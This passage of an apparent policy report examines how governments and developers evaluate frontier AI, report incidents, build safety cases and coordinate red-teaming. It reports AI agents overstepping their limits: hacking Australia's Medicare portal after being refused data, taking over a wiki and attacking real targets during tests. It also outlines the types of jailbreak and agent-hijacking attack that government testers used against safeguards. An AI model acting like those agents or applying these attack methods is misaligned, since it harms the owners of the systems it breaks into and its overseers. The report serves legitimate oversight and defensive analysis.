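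Some failures are hard to notice even with good logs. After release, the correct answers needed to check a system's output may arrive late or never, so its accuracy can decline unnoticed. A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not show up in any single incident report. Human interaction with AI came up more among workshop participants than in the papers, which could mean that researchers have neglected it.

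The report is a useful catalogue of problems, but it doesn't show how often they lead to harm. Its counts of remarks measure what participants wanted to discuss, and the participants were not a representative sample. The workshops also took place before the agent incidents of 2026. One participant's question turned out to be timely: "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

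### Who has to report an incident

The law gives a partial answer, which depends on where the developer operates:

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
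| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets specific deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California shortens its limit to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

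The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's definition covers harm from catastrophic risks, deaths or injuries after a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls. If an agent broke into a government website without hurting anyone, the break-in would probably not qualify. The EU's Code explicitly mentions cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act applies to models on the European market, so it is less clear whether it covers unreleased models.

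Even one organisation can apply a definition inconsistently. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) treats an outage on 19 July as fitting the definition because it disrupted users. Six days later, OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) treats a similar outage as falling outside the definition because it caused no harm of the kinds in the framework. A count of incidents based on such labels could rise or fall without any change in how well AI systems work.

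Voluntary disclosure can cover cases that fall below the legal thresholds or happen in countries with no reporting law. It can also include more detail than a form would require, as UK AISI's account of its own July incident did. But the company decides what to disclose and when. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

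OpenAI responded by promising a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents, as MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reported on 5 September. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. It said it would take up to six business days to publish incidents ready for disclosure, and up to 12 for those needing a minor investigation. By then it had written to the Australian government about a much older incident.

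### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased agent without the usual public safeguards to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run its own commands on the portal's server without an account or password.

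Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The agent read aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and the government considered the impact minor.

The case is important because news of the breach was slow to spread. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public.

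Staff didn't see the email until the following afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the flaw on 19 September. That afternoon an aide to the responsible minister had asked whether the agency had involved the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

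OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and the report took nine days to reach the institute. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days, because such deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. If the EU Code's five-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by about 17 August, still nearly two months after the breach.

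Finding incidents sooner may therefore matter more than reporting them faster. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitors models in training in real time. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This single case supports the idea only weakly. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

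Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. Waiting has some merit, since early reports are often wrong and a government that receives hundreds of them may miss the serious ones. But a short first report followed by a fuller one avoids most of this problem, and with an early report Services Australia could have closed the flaw weeks sooner.

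On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government has not published the full review. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations only ask officials to consider reporting deadlines, so companies have no new duty yet.

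A duty to report breaches may not be enough to ensure prompt reporting. Services Australia already has to report serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, but auditors found that it reported 117 of 165 such breaches 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI took less time than that to send its email after discovering the Medicare breach.

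### Figures that only the developer can check

Services Australia could compare OpenAI's account of the breach with its own logs, but nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for most of what the company says about its search for other incidents. OpenAI told Australians that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to review 50 petabytes of data. Kwon added that the share of the company's computing power devoted to improving alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage".

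Some of these figures can be checked against each other. The spending works out at about $71 per chip per day, or $3 an hour, which is a plausible rental price for a high-end chip. This suggests that the reported scale of the effort is accurate, but it doesn't show how many incidents the search missed, which a government would most like to know. The alignment figure is harder to interpret, because companies can count very different work as alignment, and Kwon gave no earlier share for comparison.

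Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites. This is reassuring only to the extent that the review would have detected a breach.

CAISI could check DeepSeek's claims by downloading the model. With closed models, government testers can repeat some of a developer's tests, but they can't observe its research or how it uses its computers. Officials rely on developers' own figures for these because nobody else has them, and UK AISI used some in its letter to Prime Minister Burnham.

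A company's figures about itself deserve more trust when they are unflattering. OpenAI says it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The company has little reason to exaggerate that number, so it is reasonable to treat it as a minimum. A claim about how much OpenAI spends on safety needs more support, such as a published definition of safety spending and an auditor with access to the accounts.

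### Asking the experts

Evaluators can interview experts on questions that have no test yet and that no developer can answer. UK AISI has interviewed experts about what stands between current systems and AI that could automate most cognitive work. It also funded the research organisation Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about their differing predictions for the automation of their own field, and about how to test for it. Interviews can draw out experts' reasons, which evaluators can turn into tests. For example, if an expert thinks models will struggle to learn from experience during a long project, a tester can measure that. Interviews are a poor way to estimate probabilities, because the answer can depend on which few experts were chosen.

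On 21 May 2026 AISI published a review of whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. It covers today's oversight methods, how well they would work on more capable models, and how they could get worse. This is a more useful form of judgement than a single prediction, because people can watch for the developments it describes. For example, oversight could weaken if models write down less of their reasoning, and by the autumn Transformer had reported that GPT-6 Astra did so.

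Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report. UK AISI coordinated the interim version of May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report's writers summarise published research instead of polling experts. They are advised by a panel nominated by about 30 countries and by international bodies including the EU and the UN. The report describes where experts disagree and leaves policy recommendations to governments.

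The report is a good guide to what researchers broadly accept and where they differ. It is less useful for recent developments because it depends on published research and many reviewers, and so takes months to produce. The Astra models and the Medicare breach both came after the February 2026 edition. A large panel may also settle on cautious wording that all its members can accept, which could understate both the risks and the doubts about them.

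Experts' forecasts have a mixed record in the work described so far. Those surveyed about the biology trial overestimated AI, while UK AISI underestimated it in its forecast for Zero Energy, so officials can't correct expert opinion by always adjusting it in the same direction. Officials can ask for forecasts that will later be tested, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with the biology trial, and give more weight to the people who turn out to be right.

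## From test results to a judgement of risk

A test score describes how a model performed under particular conditions. To judge risk from it, an adviser also needs to know who might do harm, what stops them today, and what would still stop them if they had the model. Two advisers can accept the same score and still disagree about the danger, usually because they have different attackers in mind.

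### Attackers and obstacles

A threat model describes a plausible route to harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides each route into an actor, a method of attack and a target. Its example is a technical person without security training who uses an AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators then look for the step that person can't manage alone. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute says it wants to identify which abilities are most likely to be bottlenecks.

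An invented example shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 20% chance of planning an attack properly, a 5% chance of doing the practical work, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials and a 50% chance of avoiding detection. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. A model that raises the chance of good planning to 54% raises the total to 0.27%. Even perfect planning help could only multiply the total by five, because one attacker in five could already plan properly. Perfect help with the practical work would multiply it by 20. A model can therefore score highly on a planning test but change the risk only slightly, provided the other obstacles remain.

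Clymer and colleagues turn such chances into a yearly figure. In simplified form, their model is:

risk = *a* × *P* × *D*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the average chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a success. The model's contribution is the risk with the model and its safeguards minus the risk if nobody had released it. With ten attempts a year, the invented attacker succeeds on average 0.01 times a year without AI and 0.027 times with it. Safeguards that deny any help to three-quarters of attackers would lower the 0.027 to about 0.014. Other defences lower the risk whether or not the attacker uses AI. For example, repairing software faster lowers *P*, and keeping good backups lowers *D*.

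Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts stays fixed, which may be wrong if AI makes an attack look easier. If twice as many people tried, the risk would double, and tests of the model's skill would not detect the increase.

### Two arguments for safety

The simplest argument for releasing a model is that it can't do the dangerous thing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. The case rests on tasks that should be closely related to the dangerous ability, so a model that fails them probably lacks it.

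The argument fails if attackers can get more out of the model than the testers did. Goemans and colleagues accept that light elicitation may be enough if attackers are unsophisticated. For skilled attackers, testers should give the model tools, refine their prompts repeatedly and train it further on examples of success. Even this may not be enough, because a government might hold a private collection of software flaws that would be better training data than anything the testers have. Goemans and colleagues suggest leaving a margin by setting the danger level lower than seems necessary.

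Inability arguments also go out of date as models improve. UK AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that models still struggled with realistic cyber-attacks that required success at several stages, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Four months later, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. The finding was reasonable for the models tested but would have been a poor basis for decisions about the next ones.

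If a model does have the ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold. That argument depends on the attackers being no better than the testers. A company can hire red-teamers who are better than a novice, as Clymer and colleagues require, but probably not ones who are better than an intelligence agency, so a sound case that the safeguards will stop novices doesn't show that they will stop governments.

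The safeguards argument also contains an inability claim. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer must show that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices along the one route the developer has tested. If the model also helped experts, or opened a quicker route, the conclusion could be wrong even if the safeguard tests were faultless. Weak elicitation can therefore undermine both arguments.

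*Safety Cases* (2024) describes two further kinds of argument. A developer can claim that a model is trustworthy, meaning that it could do harm but reliably won't, or can defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust. Neither argument is strong yet. Mythos 5 attacked real targets during a test, and nobody has yet shown that an AI adviser would reliably detect such a tendency.

### The safety case

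A safety case joins these arguments and their evidence in a single structure. British nuclear operators were the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and several other industries followed. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test.

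Goemans and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI, wrote their template for inability arguments about cyber-attacks. They also list "defeaters", the ways in which each claim could turn out to be false:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen threat models cover the easiest serious attacks | Earlier research, outside experts | Some methods of attack are state secrets |
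| The developer will notice and stop new kinds of attack | Monitoring, a plan for taking the model offline | Harm comes too fast, or the company is reluctant to withdraw a product |
| The test tasks stand in for real attacks | Trials with people at each skill level, expert opinion | Evaluators choose tasks that the model does badly |
| The model can't raise a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | Test scores, independent review | Mistakes in running or interpreting the tests |
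| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Transcripts, further training of the model | Attackers have better data, or the model underperforms on purpose |

Testing the easiest attacks first saves work, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. But AI abilities are uneven. In Active Site's trial, for example, models gave usable instructions for growing cells but wrong sequences for assembling DNA. A model could therefore fail an easy task and still help with a harder one.

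If an adviser is 90% sure of each of the five claims in the table, the claims are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the adviser should be only 0.9^5 ≈ 59% sure of the conclusion. The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest adding probabilities. They say that perhaps the core challenge for such cases is uncertainty about whether the analysis is complete, since nobody can prove that the list of threat models leaves nothing out.

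A safety case is useful mainly because critics can see which claim they dispute. The template covers the decision to release a model, but safety engineers expect a case to begin with development and last until the system is retired. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had not been released, so a case written for its launch would have come too late.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

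Developers usually answer this with capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company strengthens its protections. METR's review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found that 12 developers had published safety policies and that nine of these used such thresholds. Their wording on biological and chemical weapons differed:

| Developer | The model crosses the threshold if it can... |
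|---|---|
| Anthropic (a policy it has since replaced) | significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them |
| OpenAI, "High" | give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |
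| Microsoft, "High" | give meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one |

These definitions don't specify how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Active Site's later analysis suggested that AI multiplied beginners' success on a typical task by about 1.4, with wide uncertainty, and it is unclear from the wording whether that would qualify. Goemans and colleagues defend qualitative thresholds because a number would imply more precision than current evaluations can provide. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier to check but may be weak evidence of real harm.

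The point of comparison matters as much as the wording. If a company compared each new model with the previous one, ten releases that each increased an attacker's chances by 10% would all look harmless, although together they would multiply those chances by 2.6. OpenAI avoids this by using a fixed baseline of 2021.

Governments mostly require companies to have thresholds and let them choose the level. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one the model hasn't reached. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies recommended that developers assess the risks before a training run or evaluation and start only when their own leaders are satisfied.

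The secret American cyber threshold is the exception, because the government sets it. Participation is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is right while the framework remains unpublished. None of these governments certifies that a model's risk is acceptable. UK AISI came close to confirming a threshold from outside when it said its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the finding had no legal effect.

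Letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable is hard to defend in principle. The answer depends on a model's benefits and on who bears the harm. These are political questions, and a company that profits from a release is not a neutral judge of them. But a government that set a limit now would have to rely on the same imprecise tests.

### Biology, where the evidence conflicts

Models beat people with doctorates on written biology questions and helped non-experts plan laboratory work, but beginners in Active Site's trial did no better in the laboratory with AI than without it. UK AISI's experts have broken the safeguards of every system they tested.

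Much of the conflict between the results disappears once each is matched to a step in the attack. The questions and plans test knowledge, while the trial tested practical skill, which a chatbot is worse at teaching. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also seemed to think other obstacles matter, since they expected even a large uplift in such a trial to mean a much smaller rise in the risk of an outbreak.

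The trial's main result should change an adviser's estimate of the risk only a little. Suppose an adviser thought it equally likely that AI doubles a beginner's odds of success and that it makes no difference. The trial had 36% power to detect a doubling, so it would have given a non-significant result 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. Given only that the result was not significant, the probability of a doubling falls from 50% to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%. The actual counts, in which the AI group did slightly worse, lower it to roughly 30%.

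The trial is better evidence that the task is hard. Only four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks, and the 95% Wilson interval for their success rate is about 2% to 13%. Most beginners would therefore probably fail under those conditions, even if AI helped them somewhat.

An adviser might sum up the evidence like this:

| Conclusion | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
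| AI has made expert-level written knowledge much easier to get | High | Evidence that people who act on the answers are often misled |
| Models of mid-2025 did not enable most beginners to do the laboratory work in eight weeks | High | A repeat in which better-trained users of the same models did far better |
| Models of late 2026 give beginners little practical help | Low | A trial of current models with at least 250 people in each group |
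| AI helps people who already have laboratory skills more than it helps beginners | Low to moderate | A trial with trained participants |
| Safeguards slow novices down | Moderate | Timing novices, or an equally capable open-weight model |

The fourth conclusion may matter most, because models supply the specialist knowledge that some people with practical training lack, and neither Active Site's trial nor UK AISI's published studies tested such people. An adviser can reasonably say that AI has probably increased biological risk, mainly by making planning easier, and that the size of the increase is unknown. Active Site's trial doesn't justify telling a minister that current models are safe.

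### Acting early or late

Better evidence usually takes time, and officials have to decide whether to wait for it. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and fully prevents the harm, and that the danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real, waiting for a decisive study allows an expected loss of *L*. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs *pL*, plus *pC* because the precaution will still be necessary if the danger proves real. Waiting is therefore cheaper when:

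*pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*

For example, a technology might have a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a precaution against the danger might cost £10 million. If the danger is real and waiting would cost £20 million more than acting now, the expected loss from waiting is 20% of that, or £4 million. Acting now has an 80% chance of spending the £10 million unnecessarily, an expected loss of £8 million, so waiting is better. If waiting would instead cost £60 million more, its expected loss is £12 million, and acting now is better.

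Supporters of waiting can point out that experts overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the biology trial. Restrictions based on their forecast would have burdened medical researchers for an uncertain benefit, and officials find it hard to withdraw a rule once companies have built their products around it. Clymer and colleagues also warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf". After several false alarms, developers and ministers may ignore a real one.

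Supporters of early action reply that *L* can be enormous and that some losses are permanent, since nobody can recall an open-weight model or undo a pandemic. Evidence can also be out of date when it arrives, as it was with the biology trial, and experts can underestimate AI too, as UK AISI did with Zero Energy. If officials wait for proof, an attack may happen before they act.

Cryptography, which protects banking and communications, is a good example of early action. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat but still urged government and industry to upgrade faster, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The US government was already pushing for new cryptography that can withstand quantum computers, so the extra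 cost of hurrying may be modest. Upgrades also take a long time, so waiting is more dangerous.

The case for acting early is much weaker for precautions that are expensive, hard to reverse and useless if the threat turns out to be small. As a compromise, officials or companies can set a threshold, deciding in advance which test result would trigger such a precaution, and then wait for that result. This works only if the result arrives in time, and trials like the one in biology take months.

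## Advice to the companies that build the models

A developer can act on a test result sooner than a government can because it controls the model and its safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI tell developers privately about faults in particular systems, and they publish general guidance on building and testing models. Companies in Britain and the United States do not have to follow either kind of advice.

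### From finding to repair

Feedback to developers was part of the arrangement from the start. When the American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to advise OpenAI and Anthropic on possible safety improvements, together with its British partner. By 2025 the work had become a cycle:

1. Government testers look for weaknesses, usually with more access to the system than an attacker would have.
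2. They report each weakness to the developer in confidence.
3. The developer decides how serious it is and makes repairs.
4. The testers attack the new version, and the cycle starts again.
5. Later, the company or the institute publishes the kind of weakness involved, without instructions for exploiting it.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes one such cycle. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's products from helping with biological misuse. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its policies, or train its classifiers further.

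OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with certain protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This helped the testers find weaknesses much faster, but a real attacker would have had far more trouble finding some of them. Such a report proves that a weakness exists, but it is poor evidence of how soon a criminal would discover it. Developers still have good reason to fix the weakness, because attackers as a group have much more time than a government team.

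According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of the summer. Getting past all of them took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

### The faults that testers found in 2025

ChatGPT Agent can browse the web, run code and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive. CAISI had early access to it and then attacked the released version. It found two software flaws that at first looked harmless because other protections in the product seemed to block their use. CAISI then combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent. This attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws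 within one business day of receiving the report.

A conventional security team might have dismissed the flaws as unusable, and a team that tested only the model's behaviour would probably not have looked for them. CAISI's team had both kinds of expertise, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for the flaws.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, including versions for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what they found. These are the main faults in both companies' systems, with the repairs that the companies reported:

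| System | Found by | Kind of weakness | Reported repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Software flaws combined with agent hijacking | Fixed within one business day |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK AISI | Universal jailbreaks against the monitoring | Monitoring strengthened and measured against those jailbreaks |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | UK AISI | Settings that let harmful content through unchecked | Product settings changed |
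| Anthropic's classifiers | Government testers | False notes in the text that misled the filter | Patched |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Government testers | Harmful requests in disguised or broken-up form | Detection and filtering improved |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Government testers | A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Safeguards redesigned |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Government testers | A universal jailbreak that an automated system had refined | Repair still under way in September 2025 |

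Anthropic could have blocked only the jailbreak that the testers had found, but it redesigned its defences because it decided that the underlying design would allow others like it. The redesign is better evidence that government testing matters than the number of faults, since it changed how the company built its defences.

The companies were also finding faults without government help. VentureBeat reported that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI, and that 16 of the attempts exceeded the company's internal risk limits. OpenAI says its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns. The institutes therefore don't deserve credit for all of the improvement, although they did find faults that others had missed.

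Official totals of the vulnerabilities found are vague. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites the 2025–26 annual report of UK AISI's parent department, which credits the institute with finding "dozens of vulnerabilities" before models were released. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports a much larger number, more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models. The two figures don't conflict, because the larger one counts successful attacks (about 3.4% of attempts), and one weakness could account for thousands of them.

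The public account of the repairs comes almost entirely from the companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete improvements by the companies, and referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did much the same. The institutes' endorsement makes it unlikely that the companies invented anything, but the companies chose which faults to describe.

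### Borrowing from software security

The established way to report flaws in ordinary software, usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is to tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre published a post exploring how far this practice can be adapted to AI safeguards. The cases above suggest that private reporting transfers well, while repair and publication need more changes.

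Engineers can usually correct a software flaw and check that the correction works. A jailbreak is often one of many wordings that exploit the same weakness, so blocking that wording may achieve little. Attacks on AI systems also tend to work only some of the time, which makes retesting harder. Suppose an attack that worked half the time before a repair, as CAISI's did, fails five times in a row afterward. If the repair had done nothing, this would happen only about 3% of the time (0.5^5), so the repair almost certainly helped. But if the repair had only lowered the success rate to 5%, five failures in a row would still happen 77% of the time (0.95^5). Testers would need about 60 failures in a row to rule out a 5% success rate with the usual 95% confidence, and that rate might be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

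Software makers announce flaws partly so that customers will install the update, but the developer of a closed AI model can update the safeguards for everyone at once. Publishing a weakness in such a model mainly helps other developers look for the same weakness and lets the public see that testing happens. However, a method that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's. Naming the kind of weakness without publishing the method is a reasonable compromise, provided the testers also tell other affected developers privately.

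Waiting before publication works least well for open-weight models, because anyone who wants the unsafe version can keep it. The delay gives the developer time to improve its next model but doesn't protect the current one.

Besides working with government testers, Anthropic runs public bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find faults. It says the bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complicated attacks that take deep knowledge of the system. Regular contact helps the specialists build that knowledge, and Anthropic was in touch with the institutes every day during the most important periods.

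### From misuse to containment

Private reports help one company with one system, while general guidance is for every developer, including those that don't give governments access. NIST's main guideline on misuse, AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers general-purpose models that could also be used to cause serious harm, such as by making weapons. NIST published a first draft for comment in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Under the draft, developers should anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for it, protect the weights from theft and measure the risk. They should then release the model only once they have the risk under control, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about what they have done.

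The first draft drew objections about who should have to follow its advice. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, asked NIST to clarify which models the guideline covered and to give examples of systems likely to be included or excluded. It wanted developers of the most capable models to follow the fullest set of practices and others to follow a lighter version. This is sensible because a small company can't afford weeks of expert red-teaming, and a weak model doesn't need it. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, pointed NIST to research on sociotechnical methods, which study a system together with the people and institutions that use it. CAISI's later guidance has mostly been about measurement and monitoring.

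AI 800-1 is mainly about people who misuse a model. By autumn 2026 governments were at least as worried about what models do when nobody is misusing them. On 12 October the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need. AISI's main reason for publishing was that models had improved faster than several of the methods companies use to manage risk and oversee them. It also said that risks were now appearing earlier, while models were still in development. For example, OpenAI had not yet released the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

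The institute's recommendations concern technical practices and controls. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It wants to work with developers to establish best practices that could later become the basis for formal standards.

Four days later NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during training and testing. They are the most specific public advice on containing agents that any of these bodies has issued so far. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* sets out the main steps:

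- **Prepare.** Give agents only the access their task needs, use computers that can be thrown away after one job, and allow network connections only to approved addresses through a monitored gateway.
- **Detect.** Define what each agent may do, and plant canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't.
- **Respond.** Shut agents down when they do something unintended or when the monitoring fails, and preserve the evidence.
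- **Recover.** Check that the monitors, logs and shutdown controls work before restarting.
- **Report.** Meet any legal duties, tell CAISI and the NSA voluntarily about incidents and near-misses, and tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

According to the National Law Review, the agencies tell developers to expect that AI agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in their controls. This is a large change from assuming that a sandbox will contain an agent. The router error in Zero Energy is a reason to take the advice seriously.

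The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's rules or security measures. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The supply-chain attack by Mythos 5 in July would qualify. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would not, because the attacker directed the agent. The definition separates models with a bad tendency from models that somebody has tricked, which need different fixes. It is harder to apply when one agent influences another. If another AI system had followed the hidden instructions that a Mythos 5 agent left in July, that system's developer would have had to decide whether the Mythos 5 agent counted as an attacker.

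The agencies also advise using capable models to find weaknesses in containment, a task they are good at, only where an escape could not harm critical systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to escape from its research environment and reach the internet. This is a good way to find weaknesses if a second barrier stops any model that gets out.

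### Turning advice into standards

In November 2026 UK AISI said it would draft voluntary standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management. A standard has to be more precise than best-practice advice, because an auditor must be able to check whether a company complies with it. For example, advice to monitor agents could become a requirement to record every action, test the monitor at stated intervals and stop the agent if the monitor fails.

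Common standards would also address a complaint from developers. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic objected to differences between the British and American institutes' tests. A company that has to satisfy two sets of testers spends time on the differences and can quote whichever result suits it.

The argument against voluntary standards is that companies will follow them only while the burden is small. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. Companies that help write a standard may also keep its requirements weak.

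A voluntary standard can still matter if customers, insurers or courts start to rely on it. A hospital could require it in a contract, and after an accident a company might have to explain why it did less than its competitors. Lawmakers can also adopt a tested standard, so drafting one early may speed up later regulation.

### Effects on releases

UK AISI does not approve or ban models, and neither it nor CAISI can block a release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when UK AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British system. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks,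 according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the accompanying plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers.

Government testing has changed what companies release. UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards while it was preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and led Anthropic to rebuild part of its defences. In 2026 OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after the institute broke them. All these changes were to the protections around a model. Neither company, in its account of the 2025 work, mentions delaying or cancelling a launch because of what a government found.

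The longest delays had other causes. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused some training because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. It says it has tightened its requirements since its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors all internal uses that involve tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. Several of these measures match the American agencies' October advice, but that doesn't show the advice caused them.

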